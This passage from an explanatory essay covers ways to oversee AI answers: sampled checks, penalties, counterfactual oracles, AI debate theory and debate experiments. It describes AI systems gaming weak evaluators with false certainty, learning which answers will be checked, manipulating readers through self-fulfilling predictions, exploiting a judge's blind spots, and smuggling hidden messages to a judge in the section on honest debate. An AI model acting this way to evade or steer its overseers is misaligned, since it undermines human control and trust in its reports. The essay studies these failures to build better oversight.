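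$$\frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

With κ at 5 minutes and R at 10, an error that wastes an hour is worth looking for only if more than 10 per cent of answers are wrong. The threshold falls to about 0.85 per cent for an error that wastes ten hours, and to about 0.08 per cent for one that wastes a hundred. Using the rule of three, Lijo calculates that 352 checks with no errors found would show that the error rate is below the ten-hour threshold. Under this model, no one could justify stopping the checks before then.

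People who choose what to check already consider some of these things. The users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight based on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This may be a sensible use of their time, but the resulting sample can't be corrected for bias because nobody knows how likely each answer was to be checked.

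### Making a rare check matter

Rare checks can influence answers they never reach. Suppose developers train the answerer with a cheap evaluator that gives one extra point to any answer that sounds certain. A wrong answer that sounds certain gains a point unless the pharmacist checks it, and then it loses L points. If the pharmacist checks a share p of answers and catches a share s of the wrong ones, false certainty stops paying when

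$$p\,s\,L > 1.$$

If the pharmacist checks 1 per cent of answers and misses no errors, the penalty has to exceed 100 points. If the pharmacist misses 30 per cent of errors, it has to exceed 143. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because the answerer sometimes loses points for right answers. If the pharmacist also rejects 10 per cent of right answers, the condition becomes p(s − f)L > 1, and the penalty has to exceed 167.

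The penalty works because training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average, and a penalty of 100 points on one answer in 100 has the same average effect as a penalty of one point on every answer. But rare, large penalties make training much more erratic. On a typical day, about ten right answers would each lose more than 167 points by mistake, and the answerer might learn that declining to answer is safest. The incentive also disappears if the answerer can tell which answers the pharmacist will check.

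### Grading answers that nobody reads

An ordinary check is also weak because the overseer reads the answer. A persuasive answer may win approval without being right, and a prediction may come true because people believed it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing from persuading the overseer or from making its own predictions come true. An oracle here is an AI system that can act only by answering questions.

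Each time someone asks a question, a random process decides whether to hide the oracle's answer. Usually the answer isn't hidden, and the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer. An automatic process then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

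Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I<sub>E</sub> a number that is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

Squared error is smallest on average when o is the expected value of F, and only erasures count, so the best answer is

$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E),$$

the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't improve its reward by influencing readers, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero. Making erasures rarer doesn't change the best answer, though the oracle learns more slowly, since it gets feedback only from erasures.

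Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. If people read this prediction, the actual profit was 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8, so the prediction was wrong. An oracle graded on published predictions would score best by predicting 10.5, because the actual profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3, or 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when people read its answers, but it has no incentive to influence what happens when they do.

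*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks usually hopes people will act on the prediction and keep it from coming true. It describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users would never lose an answer.

The original design suits questions whose outcomes a machine can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. The automatic grader must also be impossible to manipulate. And people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting what happens after people read the second one's answer. At the helpline, a patient whose answer was erased would still need advice. If the pharmacist gave it, the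 oracle would be predicting what happens to patients who follow the pharmacist's advice.

### When the system should ask for a check

The answerer can also choose which of its answers the pharmacist sees. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI system and a human overseer. At each step, the AI either acts alone ("play") or asks for a check ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

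In the main version, both receive the same reward. They lose λ points for an unsafe action, c<sub>ask</sub> for each request and c<sub>over</sub> for each act of oversight. If oversight reliably prevents harm, and later steps don't matter, a check is worthwhile when the probability q of an unsafe action satisfies

$$q\lambda > c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}.$$

One experiment uses a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each, so a check is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.4 per cent.

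Overman and Bayati also prove that in some games where the rewards differ, if the AI does better by acting alone at some step, the human does no worse. The proof assumes that the human gains nothing merely from being asked more often. It also requires a shared measure that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever only that player changes behaviour. When the rewards are identical, the result is true by definition. In either case, the guarantee concerns the rewards the designers wrote down, and an AI has no reason to ask about a harm they left out.

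In the first experiment, an AI crossed a grid where the researchers had added lava after its original training. The overseer knew only how to avoid the next dangerous square, not how to reach the goal. The AI and the overseer learned to avoid the lava completely while using checks on 28.2 per cent of steps.

The second experiment used 144 tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked for a check at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The rate for safe steps would still be too high for the helpline, because the pharmacist can handle 100 requests a day and would get about 390 needless ones. The researchers had also decided beforehand which steps were risky and how severe each harm was, so the AI could learn from penalties that a real helpline might be able to assign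 only after patients had come to harm.

A system that learns from the help it gets should need less of it over time. Suppose patients' questions fall into 2,000 kinds, and one reply from the pharmacist settles each kind for good. An answerer that asks only about new kinds will make at most 2,000 requests, however many patients it serves, and the pharmacist can handle them in 20 working days. But most of the kinds might appear on the first day, and the answerer would have to decline those questions until the pharmacist reached them. The method also works only if the answerer recognises when a question is new. If it treats a question about a new drug as a familiar one, it won't ask the pharmacist.

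A system's ability to recognise when it needs human review can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A difference in this ability could explain the gap.

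### Errors that cannot be undone

With one wrong answer in 1,000 and 100 random checks a day, the pharmacist finds the first error after ten days on average, or about 14 if they miss 30 per cent of the errors they check. By then the answerer has given 100 to 140 wrong answers. If the mistake was an instruction to take a tablet before meals instead of after, the developers can correct the answerer and write to everyone affected. The harm depends mainly on how long the fault lasts before someone finds it.

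If an answer recommends ten times the safe dose, the first patient to follow it may die, and a check the next day protects only later patients. With random checks, the chance that the pharmacist sees the answer before the first patient does is 1 per cent. Because the pharmacist misses some errors, the chance of stopping the answer in time is 0.7 per cent.

A long clean record doesn't rule out rare fatal answers. Showing that fewer than one answer in a million is fatal would take about three million checks that find no fatal answers, which is 82 years' work for one pharmacist. A system that learns only from its mistakes also has to make each kind of mistake at least once before it can learn to avoid it.

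The helpline can stop more dangerous errors by checking the riskiest answers before it sends them. If 80 answers a day give doses of drugs that can kill in overdose, the pharmacist can read all 80 first and still have 20 checks left for a random sample of the rest. A pharmacist who misses 30 per cent of errors would then stop 70 per cent of the dangerous errors instead of 0.7 per cent. To catch the others, the helpline would need a second safeguard, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

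Overman and Bayati take a similarly strict approach in another of their theorems. They first rule out every way of behaving that has any chance of an unsafe action, then look among the rest for the one that needs the least oversight. This works if the designers can specify all the unsafe actions and some available way of behaving avoids them. A helpline can list the drugs that kill in overdose, but it would be much harder to list every sentence that could lead a patient to take too much.

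## Letting AI debaters find the point to check

When the pharmacist checks answers at random, most of the checks go to correct answers. Developers can instead reward a second AI system for finding the mistake. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a model, picks the winner. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that when a question was too large for the judge, the debaters would narrow it to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle directly.

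In the standard illustration, both debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. One debater says it shows a cat and the other says a dog. The judge is allowed to look at a single pixel.

A pixel chosen at random would be useless, because a brown one could belong to either a cat or a dog. A pixel becomes informative only after the debaters have committed to specific claims about the image. Suppose the animal is a cat. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains an eye with a narrow, upright pupil. The other debater has to claim that the pupil is round, because a dog's pupil is round. The honest debater then names a pixel just to the left of the pupil's centre, which would be black if the pupil were round and green if it were narrow, and the judge sees that it is green.

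A dishonest debater who makes a false claim about the whole picture has to make another about some part of it, and then about a smaller part. If each exchange halves the disputed area, 20 exchanges narrow a picture of about a million pixels to a single pixel. A debate follows only one branch of a question, while a group that splits the question up without an opponent has to answer every subquestion. The judge still has to understand the links between the claims, including why a narrow pupil means a cat.

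### Writing out every step

Cross-examination gets to the disputed point faster. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can't change her earlier steps to suit Bob's objection.

Suppose Alice argues that a patient at the helpline has no reason to avoid ibuprofen. The patient's record shows that she takes warfarin but no other blood thinner and has never had kidney disease or a stomach ulcer. The table shows two ways Alice could reach her false conclusion.

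| Step | Correct value | Alice's first version | Alice's second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She takes warfarin or another blood thinner | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. She has had kidney disease or an ulcer | No | No | No |
| 3. Step 1 or step 2 gives her a reason to avoid ibuprofen | Yes | No | No |
| Where Bob points | | Step 3 | Step 1 |

In the first version, step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. In the second, step 3 does follow, but step 1 contradicts the record. Alice can change where the error occurs, but she can't reach a false conclusion without an error in at least one step.

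### How many bits the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They treat a question as a function f that takes an input of n bits and returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no). One debater argues for each answer, and the two take turns writing messages. The judge follows a fixed rule and reads bits from the input and the debate one at a time. Each bit can determine where the judge looks next.

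The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that such a rule can read in the worst case while ensuring that the honest debater can always win. The length of the debate doesn't count toward this number.

Now suppose that a circuit can compute f. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. For example, an OR gate produces 1 if either of its inputs is 1. If the circuit has s gates, then

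$$DQC(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

The proof uses cross-examination:

1. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob, who argues that the answer is 1, names one gate. Naming one of s gates takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits.
3. The judge reads the name, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, which are three more bits.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise, Alice wins.

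If the answer is 0, Alice can write down all the correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the answer is 1, Alice might write 1 at the final gate, and Bob can point there. Otherwise, at least one of her values is wrong, and Bob can point to the first gate with a wrong value, working forward from the input. Both of that gate's inputs are right, so its value can't follow from them.

For a circuit with a million gates, log<sub>2</sub> s is about 19.9, so Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate and the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a billion gates, the judge would read 33 bits. The method saves nothing on small problems. The three-step argument about ibuprofen would take five bits, and the judge could instead read the four facts in the patient's record.

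The same paper also proves a bound of the circuit's depth plus one, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, much as in the dispute over the photograph, until they reach one bit of the original input. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000 could take 1,001 bits instead of 23.

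### Which questions need so little reading

The main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* identifies every question for which this kind of reading grows only with the logarithm of the input's length:

$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE is the class of yes-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. The class includes questions about who would win certain two-player games with perfect play. "/poly" means that the computer may also have some notes prepared in advance, which can be different for each input length but whose size has the same kind of limit. O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of log n, once n is large.

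Computer scientists already knew that debates could settle every PSPACE question if the judge could read the whole debate and do a reasonable amount of calculation. The new step is to apply cross-examination to the judge's calculation. Alice writes it out for the judge, and Bob points to one error in it. If the calculation takes n<sup>c</sup> gates, the judge reads only c log<sub>2</sub> n + 3 bits.

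In the other direction, a judge who reads only a log<sub>2</sub> n bits has at most n<sup>a</sup> possible sequences of readings. These all fit in a lookup table of reasonable size, which can serve as the notes.

A judge can't manage with much less. After each bit, the judge has at most two choices of where to look next, so a rule that reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the rule must be able to reach all n of them, which requires

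$$DQC(f) > \log_2 n.$$

For an input of a million bits, the judge must therefore read at least 20. If the judge may pick bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, the minimum falls by at most three bits.

The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for every problem. If the judge's original calculation takes n<sup>3</sup> gates, where n is the input length in bits, the proof guarantees only that 63 queries are enough. Still, nobody is likely to show soon that an ordinary problem needs many more than 20. Proving that a problem needs at least log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 queries would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

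Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes an older theorem that appears even stronger. A judge who chooses places at random can settle any PSPACE question by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it is. But that number excludes the input, which the judge can read in full, and the judge catches a false claim only with some fixed probability. The judge also still has to choose where to read, which in Drucker's version takes slightly more than log<sub>2</sub> s coin tosses instead of an address from Bob.

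### One judgment in 23 bits

For a million-gate circuit, 20 of the 23 bits are an address that a computer can look up. The person only judges whether a single step follows from its inputs, answering yes or no.

In an argument written in ordinary language, that judgment could be much harder than checking a gate. One step might be "this trial shows that the two drugs are safe together", and the pharmacist would have to read the trial to judge it. The number of bits in the theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much time a judge needs. The number of judgments matters more. If each debate ends in one disputed step, the pharmacist's 100 verdicts a day can settle 100 debates, however long the arguments are. That is enough for the helpline's 10,000 answers only if Bob objects to no more than one in a hundred.

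The judge also has to be right about that step. Judging one step leaves fewer chances for a mistake than judging every step of a long argument. But a dishonest Bob will choose the step the judge is most likely to get wrong, so a single point on which the pharmacist is reliably mistaken may be enough to defeat a sound argument.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest Bob can always find the error, and that someone can write the question as a computation with known rules. "Does this patient have a reason to avoid ibuprofen?" meets the second assumption if the helpline has a complete list of reasons. "Is this the best painkiller for her?" has no agreed list of steps, so the debaters would first have to argue about what the steps should be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries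 as the theory predicts.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes to make a 600-digit number N. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that no whole number between 2 and the square root of N divides N. She splits that range into 1,000 parts and claims that each part contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob knows this, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one.

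If Bob guesses, he has one chance in 1,000 of choosing the right part. Alice then splits that part into another 1,000, and his chance of being right twice is one in a million. It takes about 100 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test. By then Bob will almost certainly be following a true claim and will lose.

In this case, he could win by presenting the quick test instead, but other questions may not have such an alternative. The judge can't reject a long argument whenever Bob says there must be an error somewhere in it, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

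### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 proposal avoided this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires a method that the honest debater can carry out. If answering the question takes T steps, the honest debater may use only about T log T steps, but must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the amount of work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

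If human judgments are fixed, so that the same question always gets the same answer, cross-examination keeps the number of human judgments constant as T grows. Alice writes out the whole computation, including what a person would say wherever it calls for human judgment. Bob repeats the computation to find any error, and the judge checks one step.

People check debates during training. When the system is in use, Alice and Bob debate without human checks, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Both debaters have to predict human judgments accurately.

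The 2024 paper also covers judgments on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, she estimates the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. Suppose she says 75 per cent and Bob objects. The judge then asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

This works only if small errors in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much. If every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most about Kε, where K is a constant. Averaging many yes-no replies meets this condition, but checking whether the number of yes replies is odd or even doesn't, because changing one reply reverses the answer.

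The number of human judgments then grows with K<sup>2</sup> but not with the length of the computation, though it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the published procedure checks Alice's estimate to within one part in 600 and draws about 20 million samples of human judgment for one disputed step. The pharmacist would need about 545 years to provide them. A version that the researchers checked with proof software uses different constants, and a practical version might be less precise.

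Doubly-efficient debate also doesn't cover every obfuscated argument. It applies when people could verify the reasoning by reading all of it, given enough time. In the example of the 600-digit number, a complete check would have to go through about 10<sup>300</sup> possible divisors, too many for anyone to write out.

### Choosing a doubtful claim without knowing which is false

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and others proposed another approach, called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. Bob doesn't need to know which claim is false. If Alice doesn't know either, she may be unable to find an estimate that is clearly wrong.

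The method requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The argument about divisors isn't stable, because Bob might give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the dispute would then depend on the difference between 99.9 and 100.

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee for prover–estimator debate has two further weaknesses. First, it holds on average over many questions, so the system may still be dishonest on a few. Second, Bob has a winning response to any dishonest strategy, but the right response may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way. The paper's method covers the same class of questions without either weakness.

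Alice again splits her claim and says which of the smaller claims are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and they repeat the process on that claim. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published studies on a question support her, 66 in all. If most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 26 per cent chance of finding a false claim, without knowing anything about the studies. But if she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, one false claim could reverse the result, and his chance could be as low as 2 per cent.

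The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Give each smaller claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more. Call a set of claims B "decisive" if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Then

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every decisive } B.$$

Bob picks claim i with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the claims she got wrong form a decisive set, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 supporting studies, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

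The chance that the debate is still on a false claim after d rounds is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false conclusion, the judge would need to repeat the debate about 3,070 times. Each repeat ends in one human judgment, so a single question would use a month of the pharmacist's verdicts. Checking every final claim would take far more judgments, because splitting each claim into 99 in each of five rounds produces about 9.5 billion final claims.

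Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. In this example, a judge needs at least 922 human judgments to be right at least 95 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different. A method might do better if it could use the rules people judge by, as some results about computer programs do, but nobody can write those rules down.

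The researchers think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that a single error would overturn, especially when every step relies on fuzzy human judgment. But at a medicines helpline, a single error would overturn some sound arguments too. A patient taking ten medicines can safely add another only if it doesn't interact with any of them. If Alice says all ten are fine and one is not, ρ is 10, and Bob's chance is no better than if he picked a medicine at random. When Bob knows which medicine is dangerous, he should use cross-examination to point to it.

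### Winning honestly while passing on a hidden message

An honest debate can still influence the judge in ways the designers didn't intend. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts would support this, and the debater can choose ones that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge, but also learns, or comes to suspect, that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked the debaters to examine.

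The researchers measure this influence in the version of doubly-efficient debate where human judgments vary. Alice has a hidden yes-no message. In every round, she raises her honest estimate of a probability by Δ if the message is yes and lowers it by Δ if it is no. Bob can object only if a single estimate is far enough from the truth.

For K = 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, changes Alice's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the shifts add up because they are all in the same direction. Until the judge has received nearly the whole message, the information passed on grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>T, where T is the number of rounds. At the largest shift, Δ<sup>2</sup>T reaches 1 after about six million rounds, though this is only a rough guide to the scale because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The theorem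 also assumes that the outcome of each step is reasonably uncertain and that the judge doesn't already know most of the message.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average error over the last W rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out, while deliberate shifts in one direction don't. Averaging over 100 rounds lets him detect shifts a tenth as large as he could in a single round. When the correct answer favours Alice, she still wins at least 60 per cent of the time if she reports honestly, but less than 1 per cent if she uses a shift large enough for this check to detect.

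The judge has to do more work to check the average. The remedy also applies only to steady shifts in probabilities, so it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention about the bridge.

### Questioning one system without an opponent

Most people who use an AI system have no second one arguing against it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what a person can establish by questioning a single system. In the paper's example, a language model has written a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition that must hold, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks a random selection of them against the original records.

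If the list has J items and at least one fails, a correct check finds a failure with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a check with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - \frac{c}{J}.$$

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after each pass. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it if the score reaches 1/δ. By the theorem, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI system says and however it adapts to earlier questions.

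If the list has ten items, the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, and δ is 5 per cent, accepting the schedule takes 32 passes. An opponent who noticed the conflict could point to it at once.

Repeated checks can also reject a sound schedule, because each check gives the organiser another chance to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of a true claim passing is at least the probability that every response is adequate and every check is correct. Even with perfect responses, 32 checks at 90 per cent reliability guarantee only a 3 per cent chance of acceptance. The actual chance may be higher, because the organiser can make a mistake in a check and still pass the schedule. At 99.9 per cent reliability, 29 checks are enough, and the guaranteed chance rises to 97 per cent.

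The method needs a complete list of items and a known minimum chance of catching a false claim. The organiser can get both from the schedule, but a pharmacist who asks a language model to justify its advice about an unusual combination of drugs may have neither.

### Learning from the verdicts

All of these guarantees concern what a good debater could do, not whether training will produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the debaters start out not knowing how the judge decides. They face a series of questions and receive a verdict after each debate, but never see the correct answers. The researchers count how many wrong answers Alice proposes.

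Scoring debaters by wins and losses, as is usual, can fail here. Bob can't win when Alice is right and argues well, so in the worst case he loses every debate whatever he does. If the designers ask only that he do as well as possible in the worst case, every strategy meets the standard, including agreeing with Alice. In one example, this leaves her permanently stuck on a wrong answer a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest counting only the losses Bob could have avoided. In the same example, Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the series of debates.

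Even this scoring isn't always enough. In another example from the researchers, opposing debaters may get half the questions wrong, whereas two that cooperate to learn how the judge decides make at most one mistake. The researchers define the debate learning dimension, d, which equals the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can be forced to make if they don't choose at random. This assumes that every verdict is right and that the debaters know what kinds of rule the judge might use. Cooperation may therefore be better for learning, but the other theorems depend on an opponent who gains by exposing errors.

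Wrong verdicts do more damage here than in ordinary learning, where the learner sees correct answers most of the time. If k verdicts are wrong, on some problems any pair of debaters will make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. A randomised strategy can keep the average number of mistakes below 16kd, but that is still many when d is large. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, but if 20 verdicts are wrong on average, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 30 mistakes. A pharmacist who misjudges 10 per cent of disputes would give 20 wrong verdicts in two days.

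## Experiments with judges who can check little

The theory of debate assumes a judge who can decide one small step correctly. Researchers have tested how well people and language models judge in practice. Some judges could see only part of the evidence, some could ask a fact-checker a few questions, and others could read everything but lacked the expertise to assess it.

Whether debate looks successful depends on what it is compared with. The baseline can be a judge answering without help, or consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Many experiments assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser will be correct 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be correct 75% of the time, which makes open consultancy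 much harder to beat.

### When only the debaters have the evidence

Most early experiments used questions about long stories. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters the story and hid it from the judge. Debate then did better than consultancy with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

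Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding the relevant passage, not from the judge reasoning better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, on tasks where nobody had hidden evidence, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without a debate.

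### A few questions to a fact-checker

A judge who can't read the evidence might still check a few facts. A researcher tested this in 2026 and published the results on an online forum. The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, then prepared 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its neighbour's.

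Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question three times. One defended the right answer and the other the wrong one, and each made three statements per debate. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge never saw the description, but it could ask a fact-checker, also Llama 3.3 70B, whether the description supported a particular statement. The fact-checker was supposed to reply "yes" if the description supported the statement, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

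| Queries allowed | Debates won by the dishonest side, larger judge | Debates won by the dishonest side, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which comes from 39. The larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 6 of the 318 debates with no queries and in 30 with two.

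The larger judge did worse with queries partly because it had only six mistakes to correct and 312 correct verdicts that it could change to wrong ones. But the smaller judge also did worse with queries, even though it had 59 mistakes to correct.

The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two kinds of failure. In the first, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker denied it. This accounted for about 60 per cent of these cases for the larger judge. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid, but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker replied "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

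That query combined two claims, so the judge couldn't tell which one the "no" referred to. Asking about the payment and the dispute separately would have avoided the problem, but would have used two queries.

The second kind of failure accounted for about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's cases. The judge asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. At the helpline, a debater who claims that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin might point out that shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription. A fact-checker would confirm this, but it is irrelevant to whether the two drugs are safe together.

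A judge who is usually right should also be slow to change a verdict because of one reply. When the larger judge saw only the arguments, it was right 52 times for every time it was wrong. Suppose the fact-checker denies every false statement but also one true statement in 20. A "no" is then 20 times as likely for a false statement as for a true one. If the fact-checker denies a statement by the debater the judge favours, the odds that this debater is right fall from 52 to 1 to 2.6 to 1, which still favours that debater.

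The last row of the table is only weak evidence that enough queries solve the problem. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3 per cent, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing none in 39 debates. The smaller judge's rise with one query is also weak evidence, since it amounts to only nine debates.

The debaters, judges and fact-checker all came from one family of models, which is well behind current systems, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. The researcher thought the first failure was mostly a design fault, which a better fact-checker might reduce. The second was already less common in the larger model. However, people also misunderstand fact-checks and trust someone who says true but irrelevant things, so more capable models may not remove either failure completely.

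### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can read a problem and a proposed solution may still not know whether the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps such a judge label solutions correctly, since developers could use the labels for training. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed as the critic, and a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

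The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles, all of which a computer could grade. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column of the table shows how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

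| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
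| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's assessment as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique.

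The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions were always present or absent together. It also can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, because the pairs that improved were the most capable.

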